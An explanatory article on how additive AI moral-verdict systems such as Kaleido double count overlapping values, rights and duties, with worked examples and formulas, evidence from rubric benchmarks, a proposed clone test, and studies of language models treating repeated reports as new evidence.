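# Double counting of overlapping moral considerations when scores are added into a verdict

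## How scored considerations are added into a moral verdict

An additive moral verdict system is an AI system that judges an action by listing the moral considerations (values, rights and duties) for and against it, scoring each one, and adding up the scores. Double counting occurs when several considerations reflect the same moral concern, so the total includes that concern's weight more than once. This can change how strongly the system favours an action, and sometimes whether it favours the action at all.

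A father's doctor says he should not drive, and his daughter wonders whether to hide his car keys. A system might list two considerations, safety and autonomy, and score each for relevance and valence. Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the consideration applies to the action. Valence runs from +1 (supports the action) to -1 (opposes it). The system multiplies relevance by valence to get each consideration's contribution, then adds the contributions to get the verdict score. The verdict favours hiding the keys if the score is positive and opposes it if the score is negative.

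The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Safety has a relevance of 1.0 and a valence of +0.9, so it contributes their product, +0.9. Autonomy has a relevance of 0.75 and a valence of -0.8, so it contributes -0.6. These add up to a verdict score of +0.3, so the system favours hiding the keys. Adding two restatements of autonomy, such as a right to self-determination and a duty to respect the father's choices, is enough to reverse that verdict, even though they add no new fact about the father or his driving.

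### The Kaleido system

The clearest published system of this kind is Kaleido, a language model that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). Their starting point was value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are many values, that these do not all reduce to a single master value, and that they can pull against each other. A model that learns from averaged opinions tends to lose such conflicts. Kaleido lays them out instead, as a list of considerations of three types:

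- Values are goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness, justice or freedom.
- Rights are entitlements or claims that a person has against others or against society, such as a right to education or a right not to be harmed.
- Duties are obligations that a person owes to others or to society, whether or not the person wants to fulfil them.

These are commonsense definitions, and they do not divide moral concerns into separate boxes. The father's autonomy fits under any of the three.

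Kaleido was trained on ValuePrism, a dataset of about 218,000 considerations attached to 31,000 situations. Sorensen and colleagues filtered the situations from 1.3 million entries that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier AI model that gives moral judgments. The largest cluster, with 732 entries, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. OpenAI's GPT-4 then generated the considerations, on average about three values, one or two rights and two duties per situation, and labelled each one as supporting the action, opposing it, or either, depending on context.

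Three human annotators checked each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three rated the item as good 91% of the time and accepted its support-or-oppose label 87% of the time. These ratings apply to single items, so a list can contain the same concern twice even if every item on it is rated good.

The training covered four tasks, which are easiest to see in one of the paper's own examples, telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings:

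- Generation: given the situation, the model produces a consideration, such as honesty or the friend's well-being.
- Relevance: given the situation and a consideration, it answers yes or no. Honesty is relevant here and economic well-being is not.
- Valence: it classifies the consideration as supporting, opposing or either. Honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.
- Explanation: it writes a sentence on how the consideration bears on the action.

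To judge a new action, the full system generates 100 candidate considerations, drops those with low relevance scores, drops those that closely resemble a candidate it has already kept, and ends up with about eight. It can then add them:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $v$ ranges over the considerations on the list, $R(v \mid a)$ is the relevance of $v$ to the action, $V(v \mid a)$ is its valence, and $V(a)$ is the verdict score. Each consideration's contribution depends only on the action and that consideration, so the formula counts a restatement of another consideration the same way it counts a new reason.

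### What the two numbers measure

The single signed valence in the car-keys case simplifies Kaleido's output. For each consideration, the model outputs three probabilities, for "supports", "opposes" and "either". Subtracting the probability of "opposes" from the probability of "supports" gives a signed valence. The first four columns of figures below come from the public code repository for *Value Kaleidoscope*, which shows the output for biking to work instead of driving. The last column multiplies relevance by the signed valence.

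| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 | +0.26 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.99 |
| Health and fitness | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.99 |
| Right to a clean environment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.99 |
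| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 | +0.12 |
| Convenience | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 | -0.71 |
| Duty to promote health | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.98 |

The contributions add up to +4.62, a clear verdict in favour of biking.

The signed version loses some information, because it gives a valence of 0 both to a consideration that the model labels "either" with certainty and to one where the model is evenly split between "supports" and "opposes". Kaleido appears to keep the three totals separate, since Sorensen and colleagues measured how evenly its verdict spread over the possible answers. They found a more even spread in situations that people regard as ambiguous or controversial. The lost information matters little for double counting, because a repeated item inflates its own side of the total in either version.

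A more serious problem is that the formula multiplies by the relevance score, $R$, as if it were moral importance. $R$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "relevant", which can differ from moral importance because of the training data. The positive examples for the relevance task were considerations that GPT-4 had written for a situation, and the negative examples were considerations drawn from other situations. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the model therefore learned something closer to whether GPT-4 was likely to produce the item. They compared the scores with human opinion by asking 18 people about each of 700 items. The correlation between the relevance score and the share of people who called the item relevant was weak, between 0.25 and 0.31 depending on the size of the model, and the largest model had the lowest correlation.

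Even if a model predicted human answers perfectly, its relevance scores would show whether a consideration applies, not how much it matters. In one ValuePrism situation, a man drives 50 miles per hour over the speed limit to get his wife to a hospital. Her well-being and respect for the law are both plainly relevant, so a model that is sure of both scores each near 1, whatever their comparative weight. Valence does not measure weight either. A valence of +1 means the model is certain that a consideration supports the action, and it can be just as certain about a trivial benefit.

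So neither factor in the product measures moral weight. In the biking example, every relevance score lies between 0.98 and 1.00, as expected for a list already filtered for relevance. When relevance is nearly constant and most items clearly support or oppose the action, the sum is close to the number of supporting items minus the number of opposing ones. The verdict then depends heavily on how many items address each concern, and three of the eight items above are about the environment.

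### How accurate the verdicts were

Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido's additive verdicts on four collections of human moral judgments, without training Kaleido on any of them. The majority-class figure is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. To calibrate Kaleido, they fitted a small statistical model that turns its outputs into each collection's labels. Delphi, unlike Kaleido, had trained on judgments of this kind.

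| Dataset | Kaleido (%) | Majority class (%) | Kaleido after calibration (%) | Delphi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 77.9 | 51.6 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 75.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.4 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| Social Chemistry | 48.2 | 46.7 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

These results date from 2023 and come from a model far weaker than those of 2026, but they show that the method could work. On ETHICS and Moral Stories, where an action can only be judged acceptable or unacceptable, the sum beat the majority-class baseline by about 25 points. The gain was under two points on Social Bias Frames, a collection of online posts, and Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social norms, both of which allow a third, neutral answer. Calibration then raised the Social Chemistry figure by almost 15 points, so the outputs contained much usable information, but the boundaries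 between good, neutral and bad were in the wrong places. The size of a raw verdict score is therefore less reliable than its sign.

Accuracy over a whole dataset also cannot isolate the effect of double counting. When all the considerations support the same verdict, as they do for stealing candy from a baby, counting one of them three times doesn't change the verdict. Any errors would occur in close cases like the car keys, and an average over easy and hard cases can hide them.

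### Why add at all

Making judgments was not Kaleido's main purpose, and Sorensen and colleagues present the sum as an easy extension. They like it because anyone can see how much each consideration added or subtracted, and because a user can exclude a consideration by setting its weight to zero. In the car-keys case, setting safety's weight to zero changes the total from +0.3 to -0.6.

Scores are harder to adjust and inspect when items overlap. If a user sets autonomy to zero but leaves a right to self-determination on the list, much of the concern for autonomy still counts toward the verdict. Three modest contributions from one concern also look like three independent reasons, and the reader has to notice the connection because the arithmetic does not mark it. Still, the reader can see and check the separate lines, which is not possible with a model that goes straight from a description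 to a verdict.

### Later systems

Few later systems score several moral considerations and add the scores, and some of those most closely related to Kaleido do not add scores at all. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) uses Kaleido to choose between patients in medical triage by scoring the relevance and valence of an attribute, such as fairness, for each choice. Two sizes of the model reached average accuracies of 80.7% and 82.6%. The system considers one attribute at a time, so it has no separate considerations to count twice. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores yes-or-no features of a situation, such as whether there is an armed attacker, and uses the scores to match the situation to a group of cases that people judged alike. Its predictions agreed with the majority human judgment about 60% of the time, compared with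 about 30% for language models asked directly. Its feature weights come from fitting human data, unlike Kaleido's relevance scores.

General-purpose language models don't compute an explicit sum when asked for a moral judgment, but their answers can look roughly additive. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models rate single acts and then rate people described by two acts. The sum of the two acts' ratings accounted for 73% of the variation in the ratings of the people. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. Every model rated a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues, even when the totals were nearly equal. Because the study combined different acts by one person rather than different considerations about one act, it is only indirect evidence of how such models would handle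 a list of overlapping considerations.

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to Kaleido's sum. Its system prompts a language model to extract the attributes of each option and weight each one from 0 to 1 by how strongly it relates to a chosen principle, such as fairness or utilitarianism. The system discards low-weight attributes, multiplies each remaining weight by the option's score on that attribute, adds the products, and picks the option with the highest total. In one worked case, a paramedic can save either a badly injured bystander or the suspected bomber, who has stopped breathing but would probably recover with treatment. Under a utilitarian target, the bystander's total is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.625 and the bomber's is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62, so the system treats the bomber.

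These weights are closer to measuring importance than Kaleido's relevance scores are, because the user specifies in advance what the attributes should matter for. On 200 triage scenarios, the method reached 79.25% accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten points above the best of the simpler prompting methods. Accuracy depended heavily on which attributes entered the sum. The 79.25% result excluded low weights using a cut-off of 0.3; accuracy was 53.5% with no cut-off and 61.5% with a stricter cut-off of 0.5. The cut-off removes attributes that have little to do with the principle, but it does not prevent double counting, since two restatements of a highly relevant attribute would both pass.

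## Why generated lists state the same consideration more than once

The repetition begins before any item has a score. It comes first from the instructions used to create Kaleido's training data, and second from the way Kaleido scores each item.

### The prompt behind the training data

To build ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues told GPT-4 to generate "any and all potentially relevant values" that people might hold about a situation, including conflicting ones. Their prompt defines values, rights and duties, and ends with an answer template with a separate heading for each. GPT-4 could write "N/A" under a heading and sometimes did; for example, it listed no rights for calling your dad on his birthday. But the prompt has no instruction to leave out a concern already entered under another heading.

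The prompt's definitions make repeats likely. They describe rights as protecting people's fundamental interests, and people usually also value the interests that deserve a right. Some duties are owed to a particular person, who will often have a matching right. GPT-4 can therefore follow the instructions and still list someone's safety three times, as a value, as a right that protects it, and as a duty owed to that person.

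The entry for "robbing for eating" repeats a consideration on both sides. In favour of the robbery, GPT-4 listed survival as a value, a right to food and a duty to survive. Against it, GPT-4 listed a right to property, a duty to respect others' property, and justice, which it explained partly by the owner's property rights. Some of the repetition cancels out, but only because the main concern on each side happens to fit several headings.

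The dataset also contains many wordings for each concern. It has about 4,200 distinct values, 4,600 distinct rights and 12,800 distinct duties. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped similar entries automatically, one cluster held 158 entries about ensuring safety, another 87 about respect for autonomy, and a third 81 about the right to property. These clusters span the whole dataset, so they don't show how many versions of a concern appear in any one list.

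The quality checks gave nobody a reason to shorten the lists. Annotators rated single items and could add anything missing, but they weren't asked about repeats. In a later comparison, other raters judged Kaleido's whole lists against GPT-4's. A version of Kaleido that averaged 11 items had a win rate of 86% on coverage and 58% overall, while a version that averaged five items had win rates of 27% and 39%. Longer lists may well contain more real considerations, but a developer who follows ratings like these will also leave more room for restatements.

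### Scoring one item at a time

GPT-4 wrote each list in one pass, so it could have avoided repeats, but Kaleido generates each of its 100 candidates from the description of the situation alone. It then scores each candidate's relevance using only the situation and that candidate, so neither step can detect a repeat.

Kaleido's relevance score, $R(v \mid a)$, depends only on the item $v$ and the action $a$, so a duty to respect property gets the same score whether or not the list already has a right to property. To account for overlap, the score would also have to depend on $L$, the set of items already on the list. With such a score, $R(v \mid a, L)$, the duty could score close to 0 if the list already had the right, and close to 1 if the list had neither. A decision analyst, by contrast, sets each weight in view of the whole list.

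Kaleido's relevance training reinforces the problem because it used GPT-4's lists as its correct examples. If GPT-4 listed both a right to property and a duty to respect property for the same robbery, both became examples of a correct "yes". Each answer is correct on its own, since both items bear on robbery. The error arises only when the formula adds the two scores as if the items were separate moral considerations.

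### Repetition in Kaleido's outputs

Kaleido filters out similar items, but it compares values only with values, rights with rights and duties with duties, so the same concern can appear once under each heading. Its output for stealing candy from a baby has seven items, all of which count against the act.

| Type | Consideration | Reason given in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Well-being of the baby | The theft may distress the baby |
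| Value | Respect for others' property | The theft violates this value |
| Value | Happiness | The theft can make the baby unhappy |
| Value | Justice | The theft disregards the baby's rights to their belongings |
| Right | The baby's right to have their property respected | Others may not take the baby's belongings without permission |
| Duty | Duty not to harm | The theft can cause sadness or distress |
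| Duty | Duty to respect others' property | Taking things without permission is wrong |

Respect for property appears as a value, a right and a duty, and the explanation of justice also refers to the baby's belongings. The other three items concern the baby's feelings. On this reading, the seven items express two concerns. Sorensen and colleagues print the labels for this case but not the scores. If each item counted as a full -1, the total would be -7, or -2 with the restatements merged, and the verdict would be against stealing the candy in both cases.

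The output for "driving at the maximum speed of the road" is more troubling. Efficiency supports the act, a right to freedom of movement could go either way, and six items oppose it. Three of the six are about safety (safety itself, a right to safety, and a right to life and physical integrity), and the other three are about obeying rules (rule-following, law-abiding behaviour, and a duty to follow traffic laws).

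Driving at the speed limit is legal, so those last three labels look wrong, and for the same reason. They would be fair if someone meant driving as fast as the road physically allows. If each label is worth one point, the total is -5. If Kaleido had labelled the three items about the law as supporting a lawful act, the total would have been +1. One misreading moves the total by six points because it affects three items. With a single item about the law, it would have moved the total by two.

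These two cases are not unusual. In at least seven of the paper's ten randomly chosen outputs, a concern appears under more than one heading. Compassion is both a value and a duty in the list for high-fiving someone because their dog died. Reciprocity is both a value and a duty for giving a friend birthday money, and education is both a value and a right for showing a blind child a picture. The list for gambling with one's boss includes professionalism and a duty to maintain a professional relationship, and the list for honking ten times at another driver includes courtesy and a duty to be a considerate driver. Ten outputs are too few to estimate a rate, and people could disagree about what counts as one concern.

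Repeated considerations can also be labeled in opposite ways. In the honking case, the value of safety is labeled as supporting the act because the honks might prevent a danger, but the right to safety is labeled as opposing it. The explanation for the second label refers to the danger of being cut off, which is an objection to the other driver.

### Expert lists in MoReBench

Kaleido dates from 2023, and newer models write better lists. The best evidence on recent moral lists comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an AI's answer. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with its own rubric. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from -3, for a critically harmful feature of an answer, to +3, for a critically important one. An AI judge decides whether the answer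 meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of those decisions.

This sum measures the quality of the reasoning rather than the acceptability of the action. An answer can score well whichever option it recommends, and a typical criterion gives credit for mentioning a consideration, whether it favours or opposes the act. But repetition has the same effect here, so a point tested by two criteria has twice the influence on the score.

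To prevent repetition, MoReBench asked for rubrics that covered every important consideration with "no overlap among different criteria". A second expert then reviewed each rubric, with instructions to merge or delete criteria that tested the same thing, and to adjust the weights of similar criteria if their combined weight was out of proportion. The instruction about weights covers a harder case than exact repetition, in which two criteria differ enough to keep but overlap enough to distort the total.

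Even so, the sample rubric in the paper appears to contain overlap. In the dilemma, a climbing team in the Himalayas must choose between finishing its research and turning back because one climber shows signs of altitude sickness. Three separate criteria, each with a weight of +3, reward an answer for:

- summarizing the dilemma between research and a team member's safety
- weighing competing values, such as research success and a colleague's well-being
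- identifying the key issue as balancing the team member's safety against the lost research.

The reviewer may have kept these three criteria on purpose, since summarizing a conflict and weighing it are different tasks. But a couple of sentences about the trade-off could satisfy all three. Together, the three criteria account for 9 of the rubric's 51 points of absolute weight, or 18%. A single merged criterion would account for 3 of 45, or 7%.

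### What the comparison of human and model lists counted

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar gave language models the same task as the MoReBench experts, which was to write criteria. They wanted to show that models are better at moral reasoning than their MoReBench scores suggest. Their prompt told each model to write at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point, but left out the rule against overlap. The lists covered most of what the experts had written, with three leading models covering between 84% and 89%.

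Zhu and Lazar then looked for points that only one side had made, in several steps:

1. They converted each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that a computer can use to compare the meaning of texts.
2. Within each side, they merged criteria whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.70, where 1 is the maximum.
3. They marked a merged item as unmatched if nothing on the other side reached 0.70.
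4. Separately, GPT-5.4 read both full lists, without seeing the results of the embedding step, and picked out criteria with no counterpart on the other side.
5. They counted an item only if both methods placed it on the same side.

Across 100 dilemmas and eleven models, this left 5,748 model-only items and 2,542 human-only items, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar chose the 100 dilemmas where the human lists seemed to have the most unmatched points, so they expect the ratio to be higher across all 500 public dilemmas.

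This ratio doesn't measure how much models pad their lists with restatements. An item is model-only if no human criterion matches it, regardless of what else the model wrote, so ten unmatched items could be ten new points or one new point worded in ten sufficiently different ways. The merging step removes only repeats with similar embeddings.

Part of the difference comes from the length of the lists. In a random sample of 100 dilemmas, the experts' lists averaged about 23 criteria and GPT-5.4's averaged about 36. GPT-5.4 also had the highest ratio of the eleven models, at 4.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the shortest lists, at about 23 criteria, and the lowest ratio, at 1.63.

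Models had 3,206 more unmatched items than humans did, and about 80% of that surplus was either practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting concrete steps, or epistemic humility, such as admitting uncertainty. Duties, rights and autonomy made up only 5%. Most of the surplus is advice about reasoning well, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of this may not count as substantive moral considerations. The study provides little evidence on whether a current model would list the father's autonomy three times in the car-keys case.

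Another figure in the study looks closer to a measure of duplication. Over the 500 public dilemmas, merging reduced 11,450 human criteria to 4,787 concepts. Zhu and Lazar don't conclude that more than half of the experts' criteria were redundant, and there are good reasons not to. They note that two criteria above the 0.70 threshold can still differ in detail. They also gave every criterion the same opening words before comparing them, which probably made unrelated criteria look more alike.

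### Direct counts of redundancy

There appears to be no published count of redundancy in model-written moral considerations, but a suitable measure exists. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) defines redundancy as the share of all pairs of generated criteria that are too similar to each other. The seven items in the candy list form 21 pairs. When sorted by hand, six pairs share the concern for property and three share the concern for the baby's feelings, so the redundancy is 9/21, or 43%. The eight driving items form 28 pairs, six of which share a concern, so the redundancy is 21%.

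Sorting by computer instead of by hand would require a similarity score. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested one such score, the average similarity of all pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and introduced eight kinds of fault, one at a time. Adding duplicates changed the score, but none of the other seven faults did. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on lists of moral considerations.

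Another way to look for overlap is to see which criteria change together. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) edit an answer so that it passes or fails the criteria in one rubric, then see how its score on a second rubric changes. They used this method to compare expert rubrics for 105 health questions with rubrics from three recent models. They did not use it to count repeats within a list, but the same kind of edit could test a single list. If rewriting an answer to fail one criterion makes it fail another too, the two may overlap.

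Other work from 2026 confirms that models still repeat themselves, but doesn't establish how often they would do so in lists of moral considerations. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that near-duplicates "occasionally" enter automatically generated rubrics. *ARCO* (2026), which studies AI agents that answer questions in several steps, gives examples of how criteria overlap as lists get longer. One list consists of the same criterion seven times, word for word, and another has seven wordings of one theme. The list chosen to illustrate diversity has seven criteria but covers only five themes.

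*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also found identical criteria within a single list, but it gives a reason to keep some repetition. In its method, a model writes criteria from the standpoint of several roles. If several roles produce similar criteria, their agreement can be a sign that the point is important, and merging those criteria could give it too little weight.

That argument is much weaker for a list like Kaleido's, where the repeats come largely from a format with three headings rather than from different perspectives that happen to agree. The number of headings a concern fits is a poor guide to its importance. Safety, property and autonomy all have familiar names as values, rights and duties, but efficiency and convenience usually appear only as values, since few people would speak of a duty to be efficient on the road. Safety has three entries in the driving list and efficiency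 has one, while in the biking list the environment has three and convenience has one. The format tends to favour concerns that people can easily express as rights and duties, even when others matter just as much.

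## What repetition does to the total, and how to test for it

Suppose the car-keys list now also includes the right to self-determination and the duty to respect the father's choices, with these contributions:

| Consideration | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Autonomy | -0.6 | +0.3 |
| Right to self-determination | -0.5 | -0.2 |
| Duty to respect his choices | -0.4 | -0.6 |

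The full sum is -0.6, so the verdict is against hiding the keys. If the last two items only restate autonomy, they should add nothing, which leaves +0.3 and a verdict in favour.

The correct total may lie between these two figures, because an item can overlap with another and still add something. Let $s$ be the share of the last two items' weight that is new, from 0 (pure restatements) to 1 (fully separate reasons). At full strength the two items contribute -0.9, so the total is

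$$V(s) = 0.9 - 0.6 - 0.9s$$

This is zero at $s = 1/3$. The system should favour hiding the keys if less than a third of the extra weight is new, and oppose it if more than a third is. Two people could agree on every score in the table and still reach opposite verdicts if one puts $s$ at 0.2 and the other at 0.5.

The two items can add different shares. If the duty adds nothing, the right to self-determination has to be more than 60% new to reverse the verdict (0.3/0.5). If the right adds nothing, the duty has to be more than 75% new (0.3/0.4).

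For any list, the threshold is the size of the total without the suspected restatements, divided by the amount the restatements contribute in the opposite direction at full weight. If the threshold is above 1, the restatements can't reverse the verdict, however much of their weight is new. For example, if the right and the duty had contributed only -0.1 each, the threshold would have been 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. A developer can therefore calculate the threshold first, and address the harder question of what counts as new only if the threshold is below 1.

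### Copies and margins

Exact copies are the simplest case. Let $c$ be the contribution of one concern and $T$ the sum of everything else on the list. If the concern appears $k$ times with equal scores, the total is

$$V = T + kc$$

so a group of $k$ equal copies has $k$ times the pull of one. When the concern points against the rest of the list, it wins once $k$ exceeds $|T|/|c|$. For autonomy against safety, that ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so listing autonomy twice is enough. A concern that the rest of the list outweighs ten to one would need eleven copies. Reversals should therefore cluster in close cases, which are also the cases where people are most likely to want help.

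If every consideration on both sides is counted $k$ times, the total keeps its sign but the margin is $k$ times too large. When the supporting considerations add up to $P$ and the opposing ones to $N$ in size, the total is $k(P - N)$ instead of $P - N$. With three copies each of safety and autonomy, the total is +0.9 instead of +0.3.

An inflated margin matters if anyone uses the size of the score. Suppose a system refers every case with a score between -0.5 and +0.5 to a person. It would refer the car-keys case at +0.3 but decide it without human review at +0.9, even though the higher score reflects no additional reason.

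Uneven repetition is worse because it can reverse the verdict. If the supporting side appears $m$ times and the opposing side $n$ times, the total is $mP - nN$, which turns negative when $n/m$ is greater than $P/N$. In the two-item case, this threshold is again 1.5, so a list with two versions of safety and four of autonomy would produce a verdict against hiding the keys, even though it repeats both concerns.

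### Why averaging does not help

Dividing each total by the number of items, so that longer lists don't produce larger scores, doesn't reconcile the verdicts, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. The four-item list then scores -0.6/4, or -0.15, and the two-item list scores +0.3/2, or +0.15. Dividing by the sum of the relevance scores fails for the same reason.

Averaging corrects the margin when each consideration is repeated the same number of times. Three copies each of safety and autonomy average +0.15, the same as one of each. But averaging can also make the case for an action look weaker when a reason in its favour is added. If the daughter finds a separate, minor reason to hide the keys, contributing +0.1, the total rises from +0.3 to +0.4, but the average falls from +0.15 to about +0.13.

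### Shared errors

Taking several measurements usually improves accuracy because errors in different directions partly cancel. Restatements give little of this benefit because a model scores them all from the same reading of the situation. Suppose the father has dementia and the system wrongly assumes that he understands the danger. If that mistake makes each autonomy item 0.1 too strong, a list with one such item is off by 0.1 and a list with three is off by 0.3, which is as large as the margin in the two-item case. Kaleido's misreading of "driving at the maximum speed of the road" affected three items in this way.

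Errors are rarely either fully shared or fully independent. If each of $k$ items has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the summed error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{k\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]}$$

For three items, this is about 1.7σ when the errors are independent and 3σ when they are the same.

By a related formula, $k$ estimates with correlation $\rho$ are worth $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones. Clemen and Winkler derived it in 1985 for normally distributed errors of equal size, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compares it with an exact calculation for yes-or-no reports. At a correlation of 0.6, three estimates are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Three lines about autonomy may therefore give little more assurance than one.

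### Weaker user control

If a user sets the weight of autonomy to zero in the four-item list, the total becomes 0.9 - 0.5 - 0.4 = 0. Removing the whole concern would give +0.9. The setting removes only 0.6 of the 1.5 points assigned to autonomy, or 40%, because the other two negative items still count the same concern. With $k$ equal copies, switching off one removes only $1/k$ of the concern.

Increasing a consideration's weight is just as unreliable. Doubling the weight of the autonomy item raises the concern's contribution to the total from 1.5 to 2.1, an increase of 40% instead of 100%. A user who switches off autonomy and sees a tie could also reasonably infer that other reasons against hiding the keys balance the danger, when the list contains none.

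### A test for double counting

These results suggest a direct test, which is to change a list in a controlled way and check whether its verdict moves when it should. One such change is to insert a clone, an exact or near copy of an item on the list.

1. Run the unchanged list several times, to find out how much the scores vary by chance.
2. Insert an exact clone of one item under the same heading.
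3. Insert a paraphrase of the item under another heading, such as a right that restates a value.
4. As a control, insert a consideration that is truly new and has a similar score when the system judges it alone.
5. As a second control, insert an irrelevant item, in case the length of the list has an effect.
6. Remove each item on its own, then remove the whole group of items that share a concern.

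For each change, the test should report how much the verdict score moves and what share of verdicts reverse. It should clone supporting and opposing items equally often. Otherwise, a general drift towards "no" on longer lists could be mistaken for double counting. It should also report close cases separately, since the reversal rate depends heavily on how many the sample contains.

The clone test needs a control that adds a new consideration, because a system that ignores every addition would also pass. In the car-keys case, the control could be honesty, since hiding the keys probably means deceiving the father. Suppose safety and autonomy alone total +0.3, and honesty and the duty to respect his choices would each contribute -0.4. In a plain sum, adding either one lowers the total to -0.1. A system without double counting would lower the total to -0.1 for honesty but leave it at +0.3 for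 the duty, which only restates autonomy.

Double counting can be measured by dividing the change in the total after an item is cloned by the original item's contribution. A result of 1 means that the system counts the copy in full, and 0 means that the copy has no effect. Exact clones are useful because the correct result for them is 0 on any moral view. A paraphrase may add a little meaning, so its correct result is open to dispute.

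Removing items shows why the group matters. Starting from the four-item list, the totals are:

| Removed | New total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | -0.6 |
| Safety | -1.5 |
| Autonomy | 0.0 |
| Right to self-determination | -0.1 |
| Duty to respect his choices | -0.2 |
| The right and the duty | +0.3 |
| All three autonomy items | +0.9 |

No single removal produces a verdict in favour of hiding the keys, so a tester who stopped there could conclude that the verdict against hiding them was robust. Only the group removals show that this verdict depends entirely on one concern.

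In a plain sum, the effect of removing a group of items always equals the sum of the single effects, here 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5. In a system that already allows for overlap, removing one autonomy item has little effect while the others still represent the concern, but removing all three has a large effect. A group effect well above the sum of the single effects is therefore a sign that the system discounts repeats.

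The test result also depends on when the tester inserts the clone. If Kaleido's list is already final, the clone adds its full contribution to the total. If the tester inserts it earlier, the similarity filter should remove an exact clone but let through a paraphrase under another heading. How often the repeats that survive the filter reverse real verdicts in such a system is an open empirical question.

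*Value Kaleidoscope* reports no clone or group-removal test in its main text. It includes a test of Kaleido without its similarity filter, but that test measured whether people preferred the resulting lists, not whether the verdicts changed. The experiments below don't test this either, since none of them used a moral verdict system.

### Repeated evidence in language models

The closest experiments concern evidence about facts. The arithmetic is similar because independent reports add up on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false). Counting a copied report as new therefore inflates the total, just as counting a moral consideration again when it is restated does.

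*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which describes a way to estimate the probability of consciousness from a set of indicators, warns of this problem when indicators have a common cause. It uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire report would give him more evidence than two copies of the same one, but less than two independent newspapers would.

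These experiments are most relevant to systems in which a language model weighs a list of considerations itself. Unlike an explicit formula, a language model might detect a repeat and give it less weight.

#### Exact copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran something close to a clone test in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They made up claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge, and presented each claim in one or more news reports from invented outlets. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.

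| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, one outlet | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 0 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 62 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 61 | 100 |

Three copies had a large effect on the two smaller models. For phi4, 55 of the 80 claims went from rejected to accepted, and none went the other way. The rise in acceptance for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any claim after one report.

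But Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, so the models did not simply add up the copies. To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, Metales and colleagues mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. Acceptance stayed at 93% for phi4 but fell to 40% for Llama 3.2, so length could explain the drop only in Llama 3.2. A clone test on a language model should therefore use several numbers of copies, since an effect at three copies is weak evidence about the effect at ten.

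Llama 3.2 accepted no false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlets rather than to the repetition itself.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated these two influences in 13 open-weight models. They gave each model two conflicting tables of facts, one from a government source and one from a social media user. The models generally favoured the government source. The experimenters then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the models' preferences changed.

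- Printing the same user's table twice moved them by about 30 percentage points on average.
- Printing the table twice, under the names of two different users, moved them by about 34 points.
- Printing the table once, with both users' names at the top, moved them by only about 6 points.

In both conditions with a second table, every model came to prefer the social media version. Printing the information again influenced the models far more than adding a second source. This suggests testing a moral list by comparing the verdict from three separate lines about autonomy with the verdict from a single line that says autonomy is also a right and gives rise to a duty. Both versions contain the same considerations, so any difference between the verdicts would come from the layout.

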